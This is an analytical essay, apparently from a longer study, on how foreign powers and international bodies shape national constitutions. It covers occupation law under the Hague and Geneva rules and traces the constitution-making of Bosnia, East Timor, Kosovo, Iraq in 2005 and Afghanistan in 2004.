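When international bodies shape a constitution, several states have to agree on the terms, which makes it harder for one to write its own interests into them. The Security Council would be unlikely to approve anything like the Platt Amendment. Terms that several states have agreed on may therefore come closer to meeting Agné's condition that foreign intervention in a founding should increase people's autonomy. In East Timor the UN also had popular backing for its main task, because voters had chosen independence before it took control.

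International organisations now defend their part in constitution-making by appealing to "local ownership", the principle that national politicians and citizens should lead the process. Saunders (2023), in *Constitution-Making as a Technique of International Law*, argues that this principle leaves open whether a constitution has been imposed when some states are so much more powerful than others. She adds that it focuses on including people in politics and neglects their control over economic decisions.

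Political theorist Jean Cohen is also sceptical. In *The Role of International Law in Post-Conflict Constitution-Making* (2006), she notes that administrations backed by the Security Council do not fall under the law of occupation, which limits how far an occupier may change a country's institutions. She thinks the principles behind that law should restrain the UN as well as a single occupying state, because either can make fundamental choices before the population can decide for itself, and a dominant power can have great influence inside the Council. She makes an exception for missions that a government has invited, as in Cambodia and El Salvador.

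"Multilateral" also covers very different degrees of agreement. The Security Council created East Timor's administration unanimously. It had not approved the plan that bound Kosovo's constitution, and the states that supervised that plan supported independence. Bosnia's High Representative has a weaker mandate than people often suppose. According to a note on a Security Council meeting in May (United Nations, 2026), the Peace Implementation Council's steering board, not the Security Council, had appointed Schmidt. Guterres (2025), in *Letter dated 1 May 2025 from the Secretary-General*, recorded that some Security Council members did not acknowledge him. Dodik used this in his campaign against the office, but he also defied Bosnia's own Constitutional Court, so a firmer UN mandate might not have changed his behaviour.

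Sharing power among many states also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Republicans could use Franklin Roosevelt's boast about Haiti's constitution against him in an American election, but no electorate chooses the Peace Implementation Council. If the states disagree, they may be unable to replace an official or close the office. In the autumn of 2026, the Security Council agreed unanimously to extend the EU's peacekeeping force in Bosnia for another year, according to 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper. Russia and China questioned at the same meeting whether the office of the High Representative should exist, and the office reported no progress on the conditions set in 2008 for closing it.

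Multilateral backing therefore improves the terms in some cases, but it cannot replace the consent of the governed. East Timor's constitution has the strongest claim of the three to local authorship, because voters elected the people who wrote it and no outside plan dictated its content. Bosnia's has the weakest claim and has been the hardest to change. But three cases cannot show that the drafting method caused the difference. The Timorese largely agreed that they wanted their own state, while Bosnia's leaders had been at war and many of Kosovo's Serbs did not want a Kosovar state at all. Mediators probably wrote tighter rules where they found deeper divisions, and those divisions would have caused trouble under almost any constitution.

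### The five questions

| | Bosnia (1995) | East Timor (2002) | Kosovo (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the text? | Mostly American lawyers, in talks with the region's leaders | An elected assembly, largely from Fretilin's draft | A Kosovar commission with foreign advisers |
| What could nobody negotiate? | One state made up of two entities, with power shared among three peoples | The UN's procedure and, in effect, its timetable | Ahtisaari's terms, including minority seats and vetoes |
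| Who could refuse, and at what cost? | The leaders, at the risk of more war | The assembly, at the cost of delaying independence | The assembly, at the risk of losing Western support for independence |
| Who ratified it? | The leaders who signed the peace agreement, with no popular vote | The assembly, by 72 votes to 14 | The assembly, after a foreign official had certified the text |
| How easily could the people change it later? | Only with the consent of groups that benefit from the vetoes, and it has happened once | Two-thirds of parliament can, normally once six years have passed since the last revision | Only with two-thirds of the minority members as well as two-thirds of the assembly |

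## May an occupying power lawfully rewrite a country's constitution?

The UN governed East Timor and Kosovo under binding Security Council decisions, which override other treaties. An army that occupies a country without such a decision has to follow the law of occupation, which requires it to leave existing laws and institutions in place as far as it can. This rule, which lawyers call the conservationist principle, leaves almost no room for an occupier to write a new constitution. Yet American officers wrote one for Japan in 1946, and in 2003 the United States and Britain set out to give Iraq a new political system.

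### The rule and its exceptions

For centuries a ruler who conquered a territory could annex it, give it to an ally or devastate it. In the eighteenth century the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel argued that a conqueror's hold became final only with a peace treaty. According to Cohen, nineteenth-century lawyers made the period before the treaty a separate legal status, belligerent occupation, in which an army administers a territory without becoming its sovereign. In 1863 Francis Lieber wrote the first code that covered occupation, for the Union army in the American Civil War. Governments agreed on an international version at The Hague in 1907.

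Under Article 43 of the Hague Regulations, an occupier must do all it can to restore and ensure public order and safety, "while respecting, unless absolutely prevented, the laws in force in the ...". The authoritative French text uses "public life" where the English translation uses "safety", so the duty extends to matters such as schools, courts and trade. Lawyers usually read "absolutely prevented" as a test of necessity. An occupier may suspend a conscription law that would raise troops against it, but it may not replace the tax code because it prefers its own.

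Article 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 is more specific. The country's criminal laws stay in force, but the occupier may repeal or suspend those that threaten its security or obstruct the Convention. It may also make new rules that are essential to carrying out its duties under the Convention, keeping orderly government or protecting its forces. Most lawyers apply the same test to other kinds of law. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, treats Articles 43 and 64 as the key provisions on an occupier's rights and duties.

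These exceptions are broader than they may seem. The Convention forbids racial discrimination, so an occupier may repeal a law that punishes marriage between races. But the exception covers only the law itself, and an occupier that wants to replace the parliament that passed it needs another justification.

The rule exists because an occupier holds power only temporarily and only because its army is there. Cohen traces the whole law of occupation to the principle that force, or the threat of it, cannot take away a country's sovereignty. An occupier that could legislate as freely as the country's own government would have most of what annexation would give it. Gregory Fox (2012), in *Transformative occupation and the unilateralist impulse*, therefore distinguishes reforms an occupier needs while it governs from reforms it designs to outlast its stay. Lasting reforms take decisions away from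 the government that the people will choose after the occupier leaves.

### How the Allies claimed an exemption

In June 1945 the four Allied powers declared that they had assumed supreme authority in Germany but were not annexing it. They did not respect the laws in force, using this authority to abolish Nazi institutions and, in 1947, Prussia, the largest German state.

Most Allied lawyers defended Allied rule in Germany with the doctrine of debellatio. In older law, a state that had lost its government and institutions through total defeat, with no ally still fighting for it, passed to the victor, so no absent sovereign remained whose laws the victor had to preserve. The British lawyer Robert Jennings argued in 1946 that because the Allies could have annexed Germany, they could take the same powers without annexing it. They would govern, he wrote, "in the name of a continuing German state".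 Hans Kelsen concluded instead that Germany had ceased to exist as a state, but West Germany's constitutional court held in 1973 that the German state had survived the defeat.

The doctrine did not fit Japan, which still had an emperor, a cabinet and a parliament, so the Allies relied on the terms of surrender. Japan had accepted the Potsdam Declaration, and in September 1945 it signed an instrument that placed the emperor and the government under the Supreme Commander. On this argument, the Hague rules protect a country from changes it has not agreed to, and Japan had agreed to remove the obstacles to democracy. But the Potsdam terms did not mention a new constitution and left the choice of government to the Japanese. Japanese critics of the 1946 constitution still argue that it violated Article 43.

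Few lawyers think debellatio survives today, because it depended on the right of conquest. Jennings reasoned that a victor entitled to annex a state could also exercise the lesser power to govern it, but the UN Charter forbids states to use force to acquire territory, so a victor can no longer claim the power to annex. The Fourth Geneva Convention also applies to every partial or total occupation, so a completely defeated state keeps the Convention's protection.

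Governments also declined a chance to approve what the Allies had done. In the 1949 negotiations, the United States proposed that criminal laws should stay in force "until changed by the Occupying Power". The Soviet delegate objected that this would give occupiers an absolute right to change them. Norway, Romania and Mexico also opposed the proposal, and it failed. A further treaty in 1977 did not change the principle. Britain's 1958 military manual cited Jennings, but the 2004 edition does not.

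The argument from Japan's consent has held up better, because a state can agree to change its own law. But consent given after a defeat is suspect. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an agreement obtained by unlawful force is void, although the convention does not settle what may be required of an aggressor. A victor that had fought in self-defence might still rely on surrender terms, but only for changes to which the defeated government had clearly agreed.

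### What the Security Council asked for in Iraq

In March 2003 Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, advised the prime minister that "wide-ranging reforms of governmental and administrative structures would not be lawful". The Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupiers' administration in Iraq, nevertheless claimed all executive, legislative and judicial authority. In fourteen months it disbanded the army, banned the ruling party and opened most industries to full foreign ownership.

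In Resolution 1483, adopted on 22 May 2003, the Security Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers and called on all concerned to comply fully with the Hague Regulations and the Geneva Conventions. It also called on the occupiers to create conditions in which Iraqis could "freely determine their own political future", and supported the formation of an interim Iraqi administration with the occupiers' help. Cohen calls the resolution contradictory because the occupiers could hardly both preserve a one-party dictatorship's institutions and help Iraqis replace them.

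Scholars disagreed over which instruction prevailed. Eyal Benvenisti, an Israeli authority on occupation law, argued that the Council had given the occupiers broad room for reform. He saw the resolution as part of a longer shift in the occupier's role from caretaker to active regulator with a duty to look after the population's welfare. On this view the two instructions are compatible, because modern occupation law already requires more than preserving the status quo.

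Fox disagrees. He accepts that the Council can set aside the conservationist principle, but not that it did so in Iraq. Almost all the Council's members had opposed the war, and he describes their support for the American reforms as tepid.

Adam Roberts, a British scholar of international relations, coined the term "transformative occupation" for occupations meant to change states that have failed or lived under tyranny. In *Transformative Military Occupation*, Roberts (2006) asked whether rules written partly for the wars of a century ago still suit such occupations. He noted that many occupiers had changed local laws without attracting international criticism. But he saw "an element of artificiality" in the idea that an occupier may transform a country only as a by-product of a war fought for other reasons.

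Nehal Bhuta, a legal scholar, thought the old law of occupation belonged to an international order that no longer existed, but he did not want a new law that would authorise transformation. He argued that a transformative occupier draws its legitimacy "from the promise of the order to come". The people under occupation cannot enforce that promise. Cohen takes from him the suggestion that the law should withhold approval and leave occupiers to justify themselves.

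A comparison with East Timor supports Fox, because the Council expressly gave the UN mission there full powers in 1999 and gave the occupiers of Iraq far less. But Iraqis could not have chosen their political future under the existing institutions, so the resolution must have allowed some political change. The resolution gives much weaker support to the new rules on foreign investment, which even scholars sympathetic to the political reforms generally think went too far.

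The occupiers could plausibly claim authority to help Iraqis hold elections and convene drafters for a constitution, but not to decide what the drafters wrote. The legal problem is sharpest for the interim constitution of March 2004, because the occupation was still in force. The permanent constitution came in 2005, after the occupation had formally ended.

### Must an occupier keep a tyranny's laws?

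The case for a wider power to reform starts from the absurd results of requiring occupiers to keep existing laws. The Hague drafters imagined a respectable government that had lost some territory and would soon get it back. Roberts describes the opposite assumption, now common in Western democracies, as good occupants occupying a bad country. An occupier that respected the laws in force in Germany in 1945 would have had to preserve the Nazi racial laws, which the Allies repealed that September.

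Some lawyers add that human-rights treaties oblige states to protect people under their control, abroad as well as at home. Grant Harris, whom Fox quotes, sees no natural limit to this duty short of building a working state with permanent institutions.

Fox answers by distinguishing three duties under those treaties. An occupier must not abuse people itself, which it can ensure by giving orders to its own forces. It must also stop others from abusing them, which usually takes better security or the dismissal of officials. Only the third duty, to create institutions such as fair courts and elections, might require new laws, and no international court had applied that duty to an occupier. He adds that many bad laws permit abuse without requiring it. If a law lets the police hold people without trial, the occupier can order the police not to.

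An occupier's order lapses when the occupier leaves, and the next government inherits the old law. Fox would accept that so local people can decide for themselves. Someone who expects the next government to use the old law will find that outcome unacceptable.

Supporters of change also claim that states have already abandoned the old rule. Brett McGurk, a former legal adviser to the occupation authority in Iraq, wrote that history had overtaken Article 43. Fox counted nineteen occupations by states since 1945, excluding UN missions, and found only four comprehensive liberal transformations: Germany, Japan, Austria and Iraq. In six more, the occupier imposed changes that were not liberal, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan and Indonesia did in East Timor. The other nine brought no meaningful transformation.

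His count shows that democratic remaking is rare, but also that occupiers transformed ten of the nineteen countries, so the rule has restrained them less than he suggests. Still, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a rule survives contrary conduct if states generally treat that conduct as a breach. Other states condemned several of these occupations, including Iraq's in Kuwait and Indonesia's, and almost no one defended them as lawful reform.

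### The risk of wars to remake countries

Fox worries mainly that giving occupiers wider power would encourage unlawful invasions. International law separates the question of whether a state may start a war from the rules it must follow once it is fighting. Almost all international lawyers think a state may not invade another to end human-rights abuses without the Security Council's approval. But if the law of occupation let the invader enact the reforms for which it had invaded, it could lawfully achieve its purpose through an unlawful war, and governments with similar aims would have less reason to hold back.

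Governments also distrust each other's motives. Haiti's 1918 constitution combined liberal rights with clauses that served its American occupiers. A general licence for liberal reform would cover such a text unless someone other than the occupier could judge which clauses were liberal and which served the occupier. Fox wants the UN Security Council to make that judgment, voting separately on the intervention and the reforms.

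Nobody knows how much the legal rule affects decisions to go to war. It did not stop the invasion of Iraq or the remaking of Iraqi institutions afterwards. But it had some influence, since the British government asked its lawyers what it could change and the occupiers sought a Security Council resolution.

Preuss (2006), in *Perspectives on Post-Conflict Constitutionalism*, gives a different reason why liberating a people does not entitle an occupier to write their constitution. If people see their ruler as an obstacle to their freedom, anyone who removes him has liberated them. But a constitution restrains people, and he thinks they can experience its restraints as a means to freedom only if they have imposed them on themselves. This is a strong argument against the occupier's entitlement. It is less convincing as a prediction of how people will respond, since Japanese voters came to defend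 restraints that foreigners had drafted.

Cohen seeks a middle position between a rigid rule and unlimited discretion for the occupier. She would keep the ban on taking sovereignty by force but reconsider whose sovereignty it protects. In 1907 the occupier was a trustee for the ousted government. If it is now a trustee for the people, it need not preserve a dictator's constitution, but it must leave the people free to write the next one. An occupier could then repeal persecuting laws and organise elections, while leaving the form of government and the economic system to those elected. This limit would be hard to maintain in practice, because whoever chooses the electoral system and the timetable also influences who writes the constitution.

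### Recent rulings

Two international courts applied the conservationist principle in the summer of 2024. In June the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia could not replace Ukrainian law in Crimea wholesale with its own. It therefore found that the courts applying Russian law there were not "established by law".

In an advisory opinion in July 2024, the International Court of Justice found that Israel had used its legislative powers in the Palestinian territories in ways that Articles 43 and 64 do not allow. The court could not see how applying Israeli law throughout East Jerusalem, or to settlers in the West Bank, was "essential" for any purpose listed in Article 64. It also held that the length of an occupation does not in itself change its legal status. Israel rejected the opinion, which is not binding.

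Both 2024 rulings concerned a state that extended its own law to land it had annexed or settled. Neither court had to consider an occupier that writes a democratic constitution and then leaves. Even so, an occupier would find it very hard to show that a complete constitution was "essential" as the judges used the word.

An occupier that breaks Article 43 wrongs the occupied country, but the new constitution is not automatically void there. The next government can keep or repeal the occupier's laws. On Hart's account of legal systems, a constitution is law once the country's courts and officials treat it as supreme. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the laws of war whom Fox cites, warns that people may become so used to new institutions during a long occupation that these are hard to remove afterwards.

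## How was Iraq's 2005 constitution made, and what became of it?

The law of occupation left the Americans little freedom to write a constitution for Iraq, and Iraqi politics soon reduced it further. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and removed Saddam Hussein. By the usual estimates, Iraqis are about 60 per cent Shia Arab, 20 per cent Sunni Arab and 20 per cent Kurdish. The Kurds had governed themselves in the north since 1991, protected by American aircraft. Sunni Arabs had dominated the state under Saddam, so they were likely to lose the most from a democratic constitution.

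### The first American plans

The Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed Iraq for the occupiers, first wanted to choose the Iraqis who would write the constitution. In *Deconstituting Mesopotamia*, Morrow attributes this to a fear that elected drafters would be Islamists friendly to Iran. Morrow advised the drafters in Baghdad in 2005 for the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress funds.

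In June 2003 Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's most senior Shia cleric, ruled that the occupiers had no authority to appoint the drafters. He wanted Iraqis to elect an assembly and then vote on its draft. An Iraqi commission spent the summer on the question, but *Drafting of Constitution and Adopting it may take 18 Months or More* (2003) reports that it could not agree whether to elect or appoint the drafters, or how much Islamic law to include. The Americans then proposed a system of regional caucuses, whose members they would have appointed indirectly. Sistani rejected that too, and the Americans gave way. He held no public office, but the occupiers needed the Shia majority's cooperation.

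### The interim law

In March 2004 the occupation authority issued an interim constitution, the Transitional Administrative Law. American officials and a few Iraqi lawyers who had lived abroad did most of the drafting, in English. Peter Galbraith, a former American diplomat who advised the Kurds, thought that probably fewer than a hundred Iraqis saw the text before it was published. The Governing Council, a body of Iraqis appointed by the Americans, approved it. Five Shia members threatened not to sign, but signed after the Americans warned that a delay would prolong the occupation.

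The interim law met Sistani's main demand. Iraqis would elect a National Assembly by 31 January 2005, and the assembly would write a draft by 15 August, with a referendum to follow by 15 October. The assembly could ask by 1 August for six more months. If it missed the deadline, or the voters rejected its draft, Iraq would elect a new assembly and start again.

The draft needed a majority of the national vote, but it would fail if two-thirds of the voters in any three of Iraq's eighteen provinces rejected it. Kurdish leaders won this rule at the last minute. Kurds were the majority in three provinces, so they could defeat any constitution that threatened their autonomy.

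At about the same time, *Constitution-Making After Conflict* (Benomar, 2004) offered Iraq advice based on the experience of nineteen countries. Benomar, an adviser to the United Nations Development Programme, recommended that Iraqis include every powerful group, allow plenty of time, and stop any one political force from dominating the drafting.

### An election without the Sunni Arabs

The occupation formally ended in June 2004, but foreign troops stayed and the mainly Sunni insurgency grew. In November, after an American assault on the Sunni city of Fallujah, dozens of groups announced a boycott of the January election. Insurgents also threatened people who planned to vote.

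The electoral system made the boycott more damaging. Iraq voted as a single national district, on the advice of UN officials who wanted a system that was easy to run. If a province had a tenth of the country's voters, but only one in ten of them voted, compared with six in ten elsewhere, it would cast 1 in every 55 votes and get 5 of the 275 seats. With a fixed number of seats based on its share of voters, it would get about 27.

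Iraqis elected only 17 Sunni Arabs on 30 January 2005. The main Shia alliance won 140 seats, a majority, and the Kurdish list won 75. Iraq allocated seats by province for the next election, in December 2005, and 55 Sunni Arabs entered parliament, but the constitution was already in force.

### One month on the committee

*Iraq's Constitutional Process II* (Morrow 2005) describes the drafting in detail. The parties spent three months forming a government, and the assembly's 55-member drafting committee began without Sunni Arab representation. Before the election, Sunni leaders had said they would help write the constitution even though they refused to vote. In late June they nominated fifteen people to join the committee. The new members had no vote because they had not been elected to the assembly, so the committee agreed to decide by consensus.

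They attended their first meeting on 8 July. Five days later, their colleagues showed them drafts that settled almost everything except the powers of the central government and the regions. On 19 July gunmen, probably Sunni insurgents, killed one of them, Mijbil Issa, and others stayed away until they had better protection.

Most of the people closest to the negotiations wanted more time. The committee's chairman, Humam Hamoudi, told members on 31 July that he would like to continue until mid-September. But senior American officials, including President George W. Bush, had made clear that they expected a draft by 15 August, and the ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, pressed the party leaders directly. The assembly did not ask for the extension. Brown (2005), in *Constitution Drafting Update*, pointed out that both Iraqi leaders and their American backers had made the constitution central to political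 reconstruction, which made failure more damaging.

On 8 August the drafting moved to private meetings of Kurdish and Shia party leaders, which committee members nicknamed "the kitchen". Khalilzad was almost always there, but the Sunni negotiators needed an invitation and seldom got one. The leaders expected to agree on a text and then offer it to the Sunnis to accept or reject.

The Americans also tried to influence the contents. On 12 August their embassy circulated its own English version of the draft, with changes to the sections on federalism, courts and rights. The embassy had just rejected a UN proposal for the centre and the regions to manage oil jointly, because it wanted Baghdad in control. Kurdish and Shia negotiators had accepted the proposal, but the UN withdrew it. The final text gave the regions more control over oil than the UN proposal would have. On 25 August Bush telephoned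 Abdul Aziz al-Hakim, the leader of the largest Shia Islamist party, to ask for concessions to the Sunnis, apparently without success.

The assembly missed the deadline anyway. On 15 August it amended the interim law to give itself another week. It then took more time without formally amending the law again, although the law required it to dissolve. Ordinary members did not see a draft between 8 and 22 August. The assembly received the text on 28 August, and none of the fifteen Sunni committee members endorsed it.

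The public had even less influence. More than 400,000 people sent in answers to a questionnaire, but none of their answers reached the committee before the party leaders took over.

### What the parties agreed

The constitution gives the federal government a short list of exclusive powers, such as defence and foreign affairs. On most other subjects, regional law prevails over federal law where they conflict. The constitution recognises Kurdistan as a region and lets other provinces form regions by referendum. It also makes Islam "a fundamental source of legislation" and forbids laws that contradict Islam's established provisions.

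Sunni negotiators never strongly opposed Kurdish autonomy. They mainly feared that the Shia provinces would form a second region in the south, leaving Sunni areas between two oil-rich neighbours. Morrow thinks more time might have changed their position, because some had privately begun to see advantages in governing their own provinces, but he admits the sides may have been too far apart to agree.

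### The referendum

On 2 October the Shia and Kurdish majority in the assembly reinterpreted the rule on provinces. Approval would depend only on the people who voted, but rejection in a province would require two-thirds of all registered voters. A province with turnout below two-thirds could not have rejected the draft, even if everyone who voted had voted no. The UN objected, and the assembly restored the old rule three days later.

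Just before the vote, the parties added a promise that the next parliament would consider amendments early in its term. In return, the Iraqi Islamic Party, a relatively moderate Sunni group, agreed to support the constitution, but most other Sunni groups still opposed it. The UN had already arranged the printing of five million copies of the earlier text, so many people voted without having seen the final version.

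Nearly ten million Iraqis voted on 15 October, and more than 78 per cent said yes. The result depended on three provinces:

| Province | No vote | Two-thirds threshold (66.67 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Anbar | 96.96 per cent | Crossed |
| Salahaddin | 81.75 per cent | Crossed |
| Ninevah | 55.01 per cent | Missed by about 11.7 points |

The constitution would have failed if about one in four of Ninevah's yes voters had voted no, or if the rule had required only a simple majority against it in three provinces. Sunni politicians alleged fraud in Ninevah, but the election commission upheld the count. The province also has many Kurds and other minorities, so its figures do not show how many Sunni Arabs accepted the last-minute promise.

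### Who imposed what on whom?

Arato, writing before the 2005 election, thought a two-stage process could suit Iraq. In 2003 no Iraqi body had an electoral mandate to make a constitution, and an interim text could restrain a temporary government while the country learned which rules worked. South Africa had used this method successfully. But unelected negotiators need some other source of authority to bind an elected assembly, and Arato found that Iraq's negotiators failed his tests for interim constitutions. The Governing Council excluded Arab nationalists, the more radical Shia and important Sunni religious groups. It worked in secret, and its powers came from an occupier that had no right to make a constitution. In a later paper that Morrow cites, Arato concluded that the only real bargaining over the interim law was between the Kurds and the Americans, because only they held something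 like state power in Iraq.

Arato correctly predicted that a single national district would leave the Sunnis badly underrepresented. He also feared that the elected assembly would discard the interim law, or that the provincial veto would defeat one draft after another and keep the interim law in force indefinitely. Neither happened, though the assembly did break the timetable and the veto nearly defeated the draft.

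Feldman and Martinez (2006), in *Constitutional Politics and Text in the New Iraq*, see the permanent constitution as much more Iraqi. An elected parliament wrote it and voters approved it. Its main principles (democracy, Islam, federalism, pluralism and human rights) were already in the programme that Saddam's exiled and Kurdish opponents adopted in 1992, and many of the same politicians negotiated the final text. Feldman and Martinez also found that the Islamic provisions grew stronger at each stage as elected Iraqis gained more control.

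Both men had worked for the American side, and Martinez advised the ambassador during the drafting. The United States had also supported the opposition in 1992. But the growing role of Islam, which the Americans had tried to limit, is good evidence that they did not dictate the constitution. The finished text also has little in common with the US constitution. Even Morrow, who condemns the process, thinks the result fairly represents what most Iraqis wanted.

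Kurdish and Shia parties therefore negotiated the constitution and imposed it on most Sunni Arabs. The Americans did not choose most of its terms, but the pace they set largely determined who took part in the negotiations. *Iraq's Constitutional Moments and the Institutionalization of Ethno-sectarianism* puts more blame on the bargaining among ethnic and religious groups, arguing that it set Iraq on an undemocratic course.

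Morrow also thinks the process helped push Iraq towards the civil war of 2006 and 2007. It probably increased Sunni anger, but insurgents were already carrying out about seventy attacks a day in August 2005, so the war had other causes too.

### The amendment that never came

Parliament set up a committee to prepare the promised amendments. Kfoury notes in *The Struggle for Iraq's Constitution* that the committee had four months, later extended to a year, but proposed none. The process had missed several deadlines by August 2008, according to Hiltermann's *Iraq's Constitutional Process Goes Awry* (2008). By October 2009 the parties had still not agreed on any amendment.

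The amendment rules help explain why. Under the special procedure, a package of amendments had to pass parliament by a majority and then a referendum, in which two-thirds of the voters in each of three provinces could defeat it. Sunni voters had just tried and failed to block the constitution with the same veto, but the three Kurdish provinces could easily use it against any amendment that reduced regional powers. The ordinary procedure requires a two-thirds vote in parliament, a referendum, and a region's consent to any reduction of its powers.

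In 2011 the provincial council of Salahaddin, where four in five voters had rejected the constitution, asked to form a region under it. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki, a Shia whose party had helped negotiate the constitution, blocked the request. This supports Morrow's view that some Sunnis could have come to accept federalism. The Shia south has not formed a region either, although Morrow thought it eventually would.

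### Oil and the Kurdish referendum

The constitution requires the federal government to manage oil from "present fields" together with the producing regions and provinces, but it does not clearly say who controls new fields. The Kurds argued that they controlled new fields in their region, and in 2007 the Kurdish parliament passed its own oil law and signed contracts with foreign companies. Baghdad called the contracts illegal, but the federal parliament never passed a national oil law that might have settled the dispute. From 2014 the Kurds exported oil independently through Turkey, and Baghdad stopped paying them their share of the federal budget.

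In February 2022 Iraq's Federal Supreme Court struck down the Kurdish oil law. Kurdish leaders replied that the court lacked a constitutional basis. The constitution requires parliament to set up the court by a two-thirds vote, but parliament has never done so, and the judges still sit under a law from the interim period. Oil exports through Turkey stopped in March 2023, after an international arbitration ruling in Baghdad's favour, and resumed in September 2025 under a temporary agreement.

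The constitution also promised a referendum by the end of 2007 on the status of Kirkuk, an oil-rich area that both the Kurds and Baghdad claim. It never took place. Kurdish forces occupied Kirkuk in 2014, when the Iraqi army fled from the jihadist group Islamic State. In September 2017 the Kurdish government held a referendum on independence that included Kirkuk and other disputed areas, and about 93 per cent voted yes. Iraqi troops retook Kirkuk within weeks, and the Federal Supreme Court declared the vote unconstitutional, citing Article 1, which makes the constitution a guarantor of Iraq's unity. The drafters had added wording on unity late in the process to reassure Sunni Arabs.

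50 Shades of Federalism's *Federalism in Iraq* connects such conflicts with the "paradox of federalism", in which a region's powers may persuade a minority to stay but also help it to leave. The Kurds have their own armed forces and foreign relations, but they stayed part of Iraq after 2017, partly because no powerful state supported their independence.

### Protests and deadlock

In October 2019 huge protests began in Baghdad and the Shia south, the Arab areas that had most strongly supported the constitution. The mostly young protesters were angry about corruption, unemployment and foreign influence, and wanted to end *muhasasa*, the division of offices among ethnic and religious groups. Security forces and militias killed several hundred people. The prime minister resigned, parliament changed the election law, and another committee considered constitutional amendments, again without result.

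An amendment alone would not have ended *muhasasa*, because the constitution does not require it. By custom, the president is a Kurd, the prime minister a Shia and the speaker of parliament a Sunni. This custom is part of what Law calls the small-c constitution, and it grew out of the habit of bargaining by community that had also shaped the drafting.

Parliament has missed constitutional deadlines, as the assembly did in 2005. After the election of October 2021, it took a year to choose a president and a prime minister. The Federal Supreme Court had ruled that two-thirds of the members must be present to elect a president, so a minority could prevent the vote by staying away. After the next election, in November 2025, members again missed the thirty-day limit for electing a president, because the two main Kurdish parties could not agree on a candidate. The interim law provided for dissolving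 an assembly that missed its deadline, but the 2005 constitution sets no penalty for a delay in electing the president.

At the start of 2026, the constitution had never been amended. All the large communities now compete in elections under it, including the Sunni Arabs, most of whom boycotted the election of the assembly that drafted it. But the parties often ignore provisions that don't suit them. Kurdish leaders defend their region's powers and dispute the court's authority, while Shia-led governments have relied on the court and resisted the creation of new regions. The communities' participation in elections is some evidence that the constitution is becoming self-enforcing, because its elections and offices are worth more to the main parties than a return to war. There is weaker evidence that its limits on power are becoming self-enforcing, because no group defends them as reliably.

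### The five questions

1. **Who drafted the text?** A committee of the elected assembly began it, and Kurdish and Shia party leaders finished it, with American officials in the room.
2. **What could nobody on the receiving side negotiate?** The Sunni Arabs could not change the agreement on federalism. In practice, nobody could extend the drafting by the six months that the interim law allowed.
3. **Who could refuse, and at what cost?** Voters in three provinces could, at the cost of a new election and another year under the interim law. The Sunni provinces tried and narrowly failed.
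4. **Who ratified it?** The voters did, by more than 78 per cent, although most Sunni Arabs voted no.
5. **How easily could the people change it later?** Amendments need a referendum, and the Kurdish region can block any reduction of its powers. None has passed.

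## Why did Afghanistan's 2004 constitution collapse with the government it created?

The American diplomat Zalmay Khalilzad helped push Afghanistan's constitution through an assembly in Kabul before he pressed Iraq's party leaders to finish theirs in 2005. The Afghan constitution took effect in January 2004 and lasted until August 2021, when the Taliban captured Kabul and the president fled. The Taliban, a mainly Pashtun Islamist movement, had ruled most of the country in the late 1990s. American air power and Afghan militias drove them out at the end of 2001, after the attacks of 11 September.

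### The Bonn agreement

The United Nations brought four Afghan groups together in Bonn on 27 November 2001. The strongest was the Northern Alliance, whose mostly Tajik, Uzbek and Hazara militias had just taken Kabul. Another represented the former king, Zahir Shah, who had lived in Rome since a coup in 1973, and two smaller groups had ties to Pakistan and Iran. Nobody invited the Taliban, who were still fighting around Kandahar.

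The delegates signed an agreement nine days later. Under its terms (United Nations, 2001), an Interim Authority would take office on 22 December. A loya jirga, or grand assembly, would then choose a transitional government, and a second loya jirga would adopt a constitution. Lakhdar Brahimi, the UN envoy who chaired the talks, accepted that the delegates did not represent the country. His adviser Rubin (2004) recalls in *Crafting a Constitution for Afghanistan* that Brahimi said nobody would remember this if the process led to a legitimate government.

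Until then, Afghanistan would use its 1964 constitution, without the king or the parliament. It was the most liberal the country had known, but it treated the provinces as branches of the central government. In 2001, militia commanders, many with American weapons and cash, controlled much of the territory.

According to Duryea's *The Roots of Collapse* (2022), Hamid Karzai, a Pashtun, became interim leader after Khalilzad pressed the king's supporters to accept him. A Tajik faction of the Northern Alliance took the ministries of defence, interior and foreign affairs.

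### Drafting in private

In October 2002 Karzai appointed nine people from a UN list to write a draft. Three months after their official opening, they still had no usable conference room. They quarrelled over Islam and over who controlled the text, and split into two camps, each with its own draft, while a French adviser wrote a third. In April 2003 they handed over a text based largely on the 1964 constitution, and a new commission of 35 members began to revise it.

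That summer the commission held 523 meetings in Afghanistan and among refugees in Pakistan and Iran, and collected 80,000 completed questionnaires. But it published no draft, because the government and the UN feared that Islamists would use one to rally opposition, so people could comment only on general principles. The report on the public's answers came too late for the drafters to use, and many people never knew they could comment. One survey found no rural women in Kabul, Herat or Badghis provinces who had heard of the process, although another found that about 70 per cent of its respondents had.

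The commission proposed a president, a weaker prime minister and a separate constitutional court. In the autumn, Karzai's national security council and some of the commission's members removed the prime minister and the court. Karzai said the court might come to resemble Iran's Council of Guardians, which can veto laws as un-Islamic. Thier, who advised the drafters and wrote *Big Tent, Small Tent*, thinks Karzai's circle wanted no rival centres of power and the Americans preferred to deal with a few people in Kabul. Rubin adds that the Northern Alliance could not unite against the change because one of its leaders hoped to be prime minister and another hoped to be Karzai's only vice-president.

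### The bargain of January 2004

The constitutional loya jirga opened in a large tent in Kabul on 14 December 2003, less than six weeks after the government had published the draft. About 15,000 local representatives had chosen most of its 502 delegates, and Karzai had appointed about fifty. Some delegates had risked murder by the Taliban to attend.

Militia leaders chaired many of the assembly's committees. When Malalai Joya, a 25-year-old delegate, called for men like them to stand trial, the chairman demanded her expulsion, and she needed UN protection until the assembly ended. Most of the serious bargaining took place in smaller tents nearby, where Khalilzad and Brahimi met the faction leaders.

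The main dispute was over the presidency. Most Pashtun delegates wanted a strong president because they expected a Pashtun to win. Many Tajiks, Uzbeks and Hazaras wanted a parliamentary system, in which they could share power through coalitions. Karzai threatened not to run unless the constitution created a presidential system. His supporters argued that a country without a working state needed one clear authority, and that warlords and drug traffickers might dominate a parliament.

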